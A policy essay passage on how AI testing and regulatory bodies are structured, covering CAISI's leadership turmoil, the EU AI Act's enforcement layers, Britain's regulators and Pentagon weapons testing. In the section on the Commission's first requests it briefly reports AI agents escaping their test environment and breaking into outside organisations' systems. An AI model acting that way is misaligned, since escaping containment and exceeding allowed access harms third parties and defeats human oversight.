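Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection, while reactor development and weapons went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. The AEC's critics supported the split because they hoped for stricter regulation, but the Nixon administration, worried by the 1973 oil embargo, supported it because it expected a specialised agency to license plants faster.

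Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny reported in 1979 that some of the AEC's promotional outlook survived at the NRC. It also found that the agency was so absorbed in licensing that it paid too little attention to overall safety. The NRC no longer had a duty to promote reactors, but it still lacked a good way to learn from accidents. In 1977 a valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and operators had misread what was happening. No clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who made much the same mistake.

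### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which Interior Secretary James Watt created in 1982, was responsible for both safety and revenue. It leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and inspected the rigs. The revenue was among the largest sources of federal income after taxes.

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the national commission that President Obama appointed, concluded that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had come to pursue revenue at the expense of safety. The agency's budget had reached its lowest point in 1996, just as companies were expanding into deeper and more dangerous water.

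Inspections suffered as a result. An Interior Department safety board counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf, compared with 10 for 23 facilities in the Pacific. Almost half the inspectors it surveyed thought they had received too little training.

The department's inspector general also found that staff at an MMS office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted meals and sports tickets from oil companies. One inspector had examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with that company. It is less clear that the dual mandate caused this conduct. The acting inspector general wrote that inspectors and oil workers often came from the same small towns and had known each other since childhood. An agency with no stake in revenue would also have had to recruit in those towns and compete with oil company salaries.

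Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the MMS split within a month of the explosion. By October 2011 one bureau handled leasing, another handled safety and a separate office collected the money. All three remained in the Interior Department, and the leasing and safety bureaus reported to the same assistant secretary. Inspectors no longer worked for a director who also had to raise revenue, but the same conflict remained a couple of levels higher. The national commission had wanted the head of the safety agency to have a fixed term and more protection from the department's other goals, but Congress did not enact this.

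In 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that the safety bureau's reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. Splitting the MMS therefore addressed the orders inspectors received from above, but did much less to improve their skills or loosen their ties to the industry. If a government moved CAISI out of Commerce, it would still have to find testers who could turn down the salaries that AI developers offer.

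### Can a safety agency be too careful?

The opposing argument is that a regulator whose only duty is safety has a reason to ask for another study. Legislators may be furious with it after an accident, but few people will ever complain that a useful plant wasn't built.

Trump made this argument in a May 2025 executive order on reforming the NRC. He accused the agency of trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without regard to the costs. He called for final decisions on new reactors within 18 months and told the NRC to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk of cancer. Congress had already told the agency in 2024 to add efficiency to its mission statement.

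The order's main evidence overstates the NRC's part in the decline of reactor building. The order says that between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that companies went on to complete, but that only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Orders for reactors collapsed in the mid-1970s, however, because growth in electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose. The two newer reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were finished about seven years late, mainly because of construction problems. Better evidence comes from NuScale, a designer of small reactors, which says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing one application. Costs like these can keep smaller companies from applying.

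A legislature can respond to excessive caution without restoring the dual mandate. It can set deadlines, or require the regulator to estimate what a delay costs. Another order Trump signed the same day went further and had the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, authorise some test reactors itself. That brings back part of the AEC's arrangement for those reactors.

The objection is much stronger against a body that approves products than against one that only tests them. CAISI cannot hold back a model, so an overcautious report from it would only embarrass the developer somewhat and perhaps reduce sales. If officials treated a CAISI warning as a veto, the over-caution problem would return, and deadlines would matter far more.

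### CAISI's year

Political leaders can influence a testing body even if its department has no industry to promote. Collin Burns was removed as CAISI's director in April 2026, after four days in the job. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen safeguards on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Some officials thought this feud led the White House to ask for Burns's resignation, according to the Hindustan Times.

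A tester's recent work for a company he must test is a legitimate concern, but Burns could have recused himself from decisions about Anthropic. If the White House removed him because of its quarrel with Anthropic, his former employer, other testers have reason to wonder which companies they can safely praise.

His successor, Chris Fall, had worked in the Energy Department and the White House science office. Fall resigned in July after three months. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became CAISI's acting director. Raman must divide his time between CAISI and the rest of NIST, and his acting appointment does not protect him from replacement.

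Meanwhile, control was moving toward the White House. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre. In October Reuters, relaying a report by The Information, wrote that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) described informal reporting to a White House office, which may well be the same change, partly carried out.

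Critics fear political interference with CAISI's findings, while others hope it will gain prominence and money. That hope has some basis, because CAISI had little influence over the people who imposed the June ban on Anthropic's models. A tester whose staff work near those people can at least warn them in time.

The records of the two new supervisors support both readings. Kratsios has told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources, but Cairncross was among the officials who told it to stop publishing. By early November the centre still had no permanent director, its $10 million allocation had not grown, and it had not resumed publishing. Its loss of independence was already visible, but the influence it was supposed to gain in return had mostly not appeared.

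The informality is also a problem because an official who gives CAISI an instruction by telephone may leave no record for Congress to find. Under the Computer Security Act of 1987, a president who overruled the civilian standards body had to notify Congress and publish the decision.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump put another group above the agencies. The Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal AI policy and reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists its four leaders:

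- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who is in charge;
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. None of the six people named is from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

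The force has 120 days to report on what role it recommends the federal government play in overseeing AI. It will also review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks, jailbreaks and other failures. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027. That may be too early to use the companies' first independent reviews under the September accord, which the companies aim to hold by the end of January.

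Trump gave the force a dual mandate of its own, to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. Clayton argues that these goals don't conflict. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, because a country that leads can deal better with the dangers, particularly those from its adversaries. This argument is reasonable for a hostile state's models but weaker for a fault in an American one, because releasing the model a month early extends the developer's lead by a month but also exposes people to the fault for a month longer.

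Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a national security matter requiring discretion and secrecy, and that this framing overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's presence counts somewhat against that view, because his agency is responsible for consumer protection. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, raised the more basic question of what government testing is for if the largest companies set up their own evaluation teams and hire outside evaluators.

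The Justice Department has since formed a task force as its main contact with Clayton's group. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the task force will organise the department's AI enforcement and write guidance on prosecutions. It will also advise on proposals that "promote SI innovation without burdensome regulation", so the officials who coordinate AI enforcement now have a duty to promote innovation too.

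### What the law can still protect

CAISI's leaders have never had the protection from dismissal that makes an agency independent in the usual legal sense. Congress could have given that protection to the leaders of a new testing agency until June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court's 6–3 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* removed that option.

The case concerned the FTC. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, and told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection for the same agency.

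In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts held for the U.S. Supreme Court that protecting FTC commissioners from dismissal violates the separation of powers. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss those who use it on his behalf. The FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, enforces them in its own proceedings and sues companies in court. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, except for the point that a body with no executive power may fall outside the rule.

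The NRC's commissioners formally had a similar protection, but Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, a year before the ruling. The FTC's chairman now helps lead a White House force, and the president can remove him from his post at will.

Removal was only one of the protections that can make a body independent, and the ruling affects them differently.

| Protection | What it guards against | After *Trump v. Slaughter* |
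|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Uncertainty about when a post ends | Still allowed, but the president can end an executive officer's term early |
| Removal only for cause | Dismissal for an unwelcome finding | Invalid for officers within the president's control; unsettled for bodies without executive power |
| Own source of money | Budget cuts as punishment | Not decided |
| Duty to publish | Suppression of results | Not decided |

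A testing body financed by developers' fees would have more to spend when developers submitted more models, which could make it reluctant to discourage submissions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but Congress still sets how much it may spend.

A statutory duty to publish would have made more difference to CAISI this year than a fixed term. In June, officials halted its reports by instructing it to stop. If a law had required CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days, with exceptions for dangerous details, it would have broken the law by following that instruction.

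Such a duty also fits the Court's reasoning. Roberts argues that presidential control lets voters know whom to blame when officials use power badly. Voters can blame a president for ignoring a warning about a model only if they know the warning was given.

Critics think the ruling could reach well beyond commissioners. Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that its language could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. If later courts read it that way, the engineers who run the tests could become as easy to dismiss as their director. The Court left several questions open, including the position of the Federal Reserve, whose independence it preserved the same day in a separate case. That exception rests on the history of central banking, so an AI tester could hardly claim it.

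A tester might have a better claim under another part of the opinion. The Court contrasts the power to sue with powers of an "investigative and informative nature", which may simply assist Congress in making laws. A body that tested models and reported the results, with no power to approve or punish, might fit that description, and Congress might then be able to protect its leaders. But the Court did not decide this. It also counted the FTC's investigations and penalties as executive work, so a tester that could fine a developer for refusing access would probably be subject to the president's control. Some bills for a new AI agency combine testing with enforcement and would face this problem.

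Congress could instead place the tester in the legislative branch, since the U.S. Supreme Court says Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions. Such a body could test models with developers' consent and report to congressional committees, and no president could order it to stop publishing. But it would depend on Congress, as the Office of Technology Assessment did until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

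## Should there be one AI regulator or many?

Most people encounter AI in settings that already have regulators, such as a hospital's software, a bank's loan process or an employer's recruitment system. A government can ask each of these regulators to cover AI, or it can create a single AI regulator that would have to learn about each field. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 combines the two approaches. Britain relies on its existing regulators, but in September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a single new one.

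### Who does what under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies build products on it. A system is the product that someone uses, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applications.

The European Commission, through its AI Office, has exclusive power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (Article 88). Every provider of such a model must document it and have a copyright policy (Article 53). Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks (Article 55). The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*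 (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation among the dangers the Commission has in mind.

The Commission can demand documents (Article 91) and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts (Article 92). If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation (Article 101). CAISI and UK AISI have no comparable powers. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate a model before its release, but the provider does not need the Commission's approval to release it.

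The other layers are mostly national.

| Body | What it supervises | Main articles | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, through the AI Office | General-purpose models, and some systems since August 2026 | 75, 88, 91–93, 101 | Recalls a model or fines its provider |
| Market surveillance authorities | Most AI systems in their country | 70, 74, 79 | Order a system's correction, withdrawal or recall |
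| Existing product and financial regulators | AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, and in regulated finance | 74(3), 74(6) | The same, within their sector |
| Notifying authorities | Notified bodies | 28, 30, 36 | Suspend or withdraw a body's authorisation |
| Notified bodies | High-risk systems that need an outside assessment | 31, 43, 44 | Refuse or withdraw a certificate |

Notified bodies, the mostly private assessors that also examine lifts and toys, have a smaller role than the table may suggest. The Act classes a system as high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs outside assessment (Annex I) or if its use is on a separate list (Annex III), which includes recruitment, education and credit. Providers assess their own systems for nearly all Annex III uses. The main exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, and even there a provider that follows the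 official standards can usually avoid an outside assessment.

### A triage tool and its supervisors

Suppose a small Irish company sells hospitals a tool that suggests how urgently a patient needs to see a doctor, based on their symptoms. The tool runs on a general-purpose model that the company pays a large developer to use.

1. *The model.* Its developer answers to the AI Office. Under Article 53 it must tell the Irish company enough about the model's abilities and limits for the company to meet its own duties.
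2. *The tool before sale.* Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device that needs a notified body, and this also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. Article 43 folds the two assessments into one, so the assessor that examines the device also checks the AI requirements, provided that it has shown it is competent to do so.
3. *The tool in use.* Ireland's medical device regulator, the Health Products Regulatory Authority, watches the market. If hospitals report that the tool ranks women's chest pain as less urgent than men's, the regulator can order a correction or a recall.
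4. *The patients' records.* The data protection authority applies its own law to these throughout.

The case is more difficult when the fault comes from the model, because the medical regulator has no authority over the model's developer. If the regulator cannot get the information it needs, it can ask the AI Office under Article 75, and the Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The Irish company can also complain to the Commission about the developer under Article 89(2), through a channel described in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

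That complaint must allege a breach of the rules on models in Articles 53 to 55. A developer could document its model properly, respect copyright, control the risk of cyberattacks and still sell a model that is poor at judging chest pain. The developer would then have broken none of those rules, and the Irish company would have to repair its tool or choose another model. This result is defensible because the company decided to use a general model for medicine and is in the best position to test it on patients' symptoms. But the arrangement works only if the developer discloses enough in its documents for the company to know what to test.

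Medical device makers have objected to having to follow both the AI Act and medical device law. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate reform of device law under which most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices and would be introduced through device law instead. The medical regulator would then have its own AI rules for the sector it oversees.

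### Four national designs

The Act leaves each member state to choose its own authorities, and four governments have chosen quite differently.

Spain created a dedicated agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the AI Act was final. It is the closest thing in the EU to a national AI regulator. But the government's 2025 draft law left biometric systems largely to the data protection agency and finance to the financial supervisors.

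Germany chose the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways. Under the bill the cabinet approved in February 2026, the agency would also be the central source of AI expertise for other authorities, while the financial supervisor and the product regulators would continue to oversee their own fields.

*Italy* divided the work by function in a September 2025 law. The Agency for Digital Italy is the notifying authority, and the National Cybersecurity Agency does most of the market surveillance. Both are close to the prime minister's office, although Article 70 requires AI authorities to act independently. A prime minister who wanted to spare a company would have fewer people to persuade than if the agencies were further from the government.

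Ireland spread AI regulation across existing bodies. It named eight in March 2025 and had expanded the list to 15 by September. It then planned a central AI office to coordinate them, which suggests that the government did not expect them to coordinate on their own.

These choices would hardly affect the triage tool, which would go to a medical device regulator in all four countries. They matter more for stand-alone uses, such as software that rejects job applicants. A complaint about that software would go to an AI agency in Spain, a network regulator in Germany and a cybersecurity agency in Italy. In Ireland it would probably go to the Workplace Relations Commission, which handles employment disputes. The commission knows discrimination law well but may have nobody who can examine the software. The Italian agency has the technical skills but may lack the legal expertise to judge whether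 the rejections were discriminatory.

Governments were supposed to name their authorities by August 2, 2025, and many missed the date. Italy's law came several weeks late. At the deadline, Germany's cabinet had not approved its bill, and Spain's agency was open but the law setting out its powers was still a draft.

The delay also held up the notified bodies, because only a national notifying authority can put them forward. In 2023, the EU had to give medical device manufacturers several more years to comply with its newer device law because there were too few notified bodies to get through the work. The number authorised under that law had grown to about fifty by late 2025. AI assessors need staff who understand both machine learning and the product, and such people are harder to find than those who understand only one.

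### What the amending law changed

The Commission cited delays in setting up the authorities and missing technical standards as reasons for changing the Act before much of it applied. It proposed the change in November 2025, and the Council gave final approval on June 29, 2026, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert. The result was Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) calls the Omnibus. It took effect on July 27.

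The Omnibus postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses affected. The duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products were postponed by a year, to August 2, 2028. The triage tool could fall into both groups, since the Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, so its maker would want legal advice on which date applies. Medical device law covers the tool in the meantime, but no older product law protects job applicants.

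The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more systems to supervise. Since August 2, 2026, the Office has had sole authority over an AI system if the company that made it, or another in the same group, also made the general-purpose model it runs on. The Office also supervises AI built into the very large platforms and search engines that the EU regulates under its Digital Services Act. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions, which include products under sector legislation, some of the listed high-risk uses, law enforcement, border control, financial institutions and the courts.

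This makes sense for a product such as ChatGPT. Without the change, 27 countries could each have investigated the chatbot while the Commission investigated its model, and OpenAI would have had to explain the same software to all of them.

But the supervisor can now depend on who owns the company. If a Berlin start-up builds a travel-booking assistant on another company's model, a German authority supervises it. If the model's developer then buys the start-up, supervision moves to Brussels, even though the assistant has not changed. The triage tool would stay with the medical regulator after such a purchase, because medical devices are among the exceptions. A small national authority may therefore be left with the systems that are hardest to investigate, where one company holds the product and another holds the model.

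### The Commission's first requests

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, just after incidents involving two developers' AI systems showed why it might need them. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests.

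The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29 and describes two sets of requests. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they included some makers of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office.

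Thirty companies is a lot for a few weeks' work, but checking whether a company has published a summary is much easier than establishing whether its safeguards would contain an agent that tried to escape. Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect an office short of time to do more of the easier work, so anyone judging the Office should look at what follows from the safety requests.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Regnier also said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with particular incidents, Cornelißen notes. Companies that have read the US Commerce Department's June letter may find the threat believable. Edwin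 Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine.

The Commission is less well equipped to decide whether a recall is justified. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models itself. Until they are ready, it must rely heavily on outside experts and on what developers tell it. UK AISI is in nearly the opposite position, with a laboratory but no power to act on the results.

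The Commission also has a version of the dual mandate. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of AI enforcement, is responsible for Europe's "tech sovereignty" too, which includes helping European AI companies grow. Since most leading developers are American, the main effect may be to make the Commission strict with foreign companies rather than lenient in general. A European developer with a dangerous model would be a better test of its independence.

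### Britain's thirteen regulators

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The previous government decided that existing regulators should apply their own laws to AI, citing flexibility and innovation, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is devoted to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

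The approach works best where one regulator knows the product well. In Britain the triage tool would go to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which runs AI Airlock, a scheme for testing AI medical devices under supervision. In October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a commission on AI in healthcare, and Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that they include more checks on devices after they go on sale. AI products change often and can perform differently from one hospital to the next, so a single assessment before sale may be a poor guide to how a tool performs two years later. A general AI regulator might have reached the same conclusion, but it would first have had to learn how hospitals buy and use devices.

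Several regulators can also deal with one product together. When Meta launched its AI agent Muse in Britain in the autumn, the Competition and Markets Authority persuaded the company to make its terms fairer to consumers. The privacy, financial and communications regulators also issued statements, and all four worked through a joint forum, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. This is a reasonable result for a system with no AI law, but a consumer with a complaint about Muse would still have to work out which of the four regulators to contact.

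Some people harmed by AI have no regulator to turn to. In *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report)*, a speech to the House of Lords, Holmes gave the example of job applicants whom an AI system has unfairly rejected, often without their knowing that AI was involved, and said that no regulator offers them redress. Education regulators also have no explicit responsibility for the technology that schools use, according to evidence in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025). Gersen calls this kind of gap underlap. It is more likely in Britain than in the EU because no British statute lists the high-risk uses and assigns each to an authority.

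### The Joint Committee's proposal

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses of Parliament, spent more than a year on these problems. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found the law "patchy and confused". It also found that developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often know less and have less money. British regulators cannot test an AI system before release or block its release.

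The committee wants an AI Bill and a single independent body with a statutory basis. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists the powers this body would have:

- to test AI systems, and approve high-risk uses in advance;
- to block a launch or order a system off the market if the risk is unacceptable;
- to write binding codes of practice and punish those who break them;
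- to order remedies for individuals without making them pay prohibitive costs.

It would also be the central place to raise concerns about AI, which would help the rejected job applicant. Separately, the committee would establish UK AISI in law and require developers of powerful models to submit new models to it. Britain would then have two central bodies that test AI, and Parliament would have to decide which one examines a powerful model inside a high-risk product. Rijo (2026) notes in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee would also ban the development of very powerful systems that could escape human control.

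Some of the regulators this would affect were less alarmed. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Regulators have an interest in keeping their responsibilities, so this view deserves some skepticism. Computer Weekly reported that lack of resources emerged as the greatest obstacle at a hearing in February 2026, where regulators warned that new legal powers would not be enough by themselves. A single underfunded regulator would have the same problem as 13 underfunded ones, although responsibility for failures would be clearer.

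An earlier review of AI in public services had already rejected a single regulator, concluding that Britain "does not need a new AI regulator" and that existing ones should adapt, according to ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*. It endorsed an independent statutory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, to advise them. The government set up the centre but never gave it statutory independence, so the regulators had to adapt without much of the help the review had recommended.

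In November 2026 the government told the committee that it would keep the current framework under review, but it did not commit to a bill, a new body or a statute for UK AISI. Days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, as reported in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The cabinet committee could settle disputes between departments, but it is unlikely to take up an individual job applicant's case.

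### Knowledge of the sector and knowledge of the model

The argument for sector regulators is that they know their fields. Engineers can measure how often the triage tool ranks a heart attack as indigestion, but it takes medical knowledge to decide how many such errors a hospital should accept in return for shorter queues. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that one regulator for every sector could lack this kind of knowledge and apply the same rules to very different uses. It could hire doctors, bankers and teachers, but that would duplicate existing regulators and require someone to decide which regulator is responsible for what.

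Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, give a deeper reason for doubt. They examine whether four popular proposals for the United States (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) are technically and institutionally feasible. They argue that a proposal can fail because it does not fit the harm it is meant to prevent, or because it serves one value at the expense of another. An AI regulator has reason to want safety, accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias, but it cannot always have all of them. For example, checking whether the triage tool treats ethnic groups equally requires knowing the patients' ethnicity, which a privacy regulator may prefer that nobody collect.

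The conflict between health and privacy rules remains even if a single agency handles both. Outsiders may also find it harder to follow a disagreement inside one agency than a public one between two regulators. But a single agency has to reach a decision, whereas two regulators can each give a hospital an instruction that breaks the other's rules.

Practical obstacles are another argument against a new body with the power to approve products. According to the policy brief on the article, Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), licensing needs a dedicated agency, clear criteria for who must apply and standards for judging applications. Setting these up would take months or years. Licensing could also burden small companies most and leave the market to a few large ones. The EU's experience suggests that setup would be slow. The AI Act became law in August 2024, but its rules for high-risk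 systems will not fully apply until four years later, even though most of those systems do not require anyone's approval.

The objection to a single regulator is weaker for frontier models than for the products built on them. Few companies make these models, and the same model may be used in a triage tool, a bank's chatbot and a program that marks homework. If thirteen regulators each tried to examine it, they would compete for the same scarce specialists. If each of the 27 EU countries hired five people able to test a frontier model, the total of 135 would probably be more than enough for one good laboratory, but no country would have enough people to run its own. The case for a single body is therefore strongest for testing the models themselves, and the EU was right to make one body responsible for that.

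Regulators may also disagree about the same product. Under the AI Act, if Ireland's medical regulator recalled the triage tool, other countries would have three months to object. If none did, they would all have to take appropriate measures against it. If Germany objected, the Commission would have to decide whether the recall was justified within six months of Ireland's notification (Articles 79 and 81). That is a long time to leave a faulty tool in German hospitals, though a quicker decision might be a worse one. Britain's regulators have no comparable procedure.

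Some disagreement among regulators is useful, as Landau's argument for redundancy implies. The Irish recall would at least prompt 26 other countries to look at the tool, although an authority without specialists will probably wait to see what the others do.

As a compromise, Holmes wants Britain to create a small AI authority that would assess the existing regulators' competence and identify the gaps, without taking over all their work. It could also lend specialists to regulators that cannot afford their own, as Germany intends its network agency to do. This would keep decisions about medicine with the MHRA and cost less than the committee's regulator, but an authority that only identifies gaps would not help the rejected job applicant. Parliament would also have to let it take any case that no other regulator accepts, and give it enough power over developers to find out why the software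 rejected the applicant.

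## What happens when the military both buys and tests AI?

The EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems that serve only military purposes, so none of the European authorities would examine an army's targeting software. In the United States, the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) decides what a weapon must do, then buys, tests and deploys it. Congress created an independent testing office inside the department in 1983 so that the buyers would not be the only judges of their own purchases. The department has since cut that office sharply and given a new board the power to waive many other testing rules. The department has barred Anthropic from its supply chain, after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its models.

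### From contract to combat

A large weapon programme usually begins with a development contract. The contractor builds prototypes, and engineers test them against the technical specification. The factory then makes a small batch, known as low-rate initial production, for the operational test, in which ordinary troops try the weapon in the field under realistic combat conditions. This test can reveal faults that never appear in a laboratory, such as a touchscreen that soldiers cannot work in gloves.

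The main legal check before full production is in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, under which a major weapon system may not go beyond a small initial batch until operational testing is complete. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the test plan, including its funding, in writing before testing begins. Afterwards the Director reports whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The department cannot make its final decision on full production until the defence secretary and the responsible committees of Congress have that report.

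The contractor's employees are not allowed to help conduct the test unless they would also operate or maintain the weapon in combat. A computer simulation alone does not count as a test. But the programme being tested pays for the test, so its manager has a reason to keep it short.

The Director can delay a test by rejecting its plan but cannot veto the weapon. The department may buy a weapon that tested badly, as long as Congress has received the Director's report. It may even put a weapon into use before the report is written, in which case the Director must report as soon as practicable. In Biber's terms, the Director is a regulator of test plans and a lobbyist on the results, though the buyers cannot keep the Director's findings from Congress.

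Software fits this route poorly. Suppose the Army buys a drone that picks out tanks on its own and a chatbot that drafts supply plans. A large enough drone programme must go through an operational test. The chatbot has no production run to delay for testing, and the Army can just subscribe to it. Its usual checkpoint is an "authorization to operate", in which an official accepts the security risk of running it on military networks. That official mainly wants to know whether an intruder could get in, and may learn little about whether the supply plans are any good. The Director can choose to oversee additional programmes, but someone must first recognise that the chatbot is important enough to include.

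### The Sergeant York gun

Before 1983, each military service largely judged its own weapons, and officers whose careers depended on a programme could influence how it was tested. Office of Senator Warren (2026), a letter from members of the congressional armed services committees, cites two scandals that led to the creation of an independent testing office in 1983: rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the test failures of the Sergeant York. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the office.

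The Sergeant York was a radar-guided gun on a tank chassis, meant to protect the Army's tanks from planes and helicopters. The Army began buying it while its radar still had trouble picking out targets near the ground. In August 1985, after operational tests that year, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the programme, which had already cost about $1.8 billion. He concluded that the gun did not improve enough on existing weapons to justify spending more.

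The new office deserves only part of the credit, because its first director started that same year. Soviet helicopters had also acquired missiles that could outrange the gun, which contributed to the decision. Still, realistic tests gave Weinberger evidence against a weapon that the Army wanted to keep.

Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the Director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and can take a concern directly to the defence secretary without anyone's approval. The Director may see any department record the work requires and may send observers to any operational test. The Director must also send Congress an annual report by January 31, with an unclassified version if the original is classified.

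The president can dismiss the Director at will but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. *Trump v. Slaughter* therefore did little to weaken this design, which relies more on access and reporting than on job security. Its weak point is funding, because the law entitles the Director to "sufficient professional staff" but sets no number.

### How far did the 2025 cuts go?

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended contractor support within seven days. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that no statute required, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

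Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. A defence official gave a lower count in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The unit-by-unit table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 positions, possibly because it leaves out units that the reorganisation abolished.

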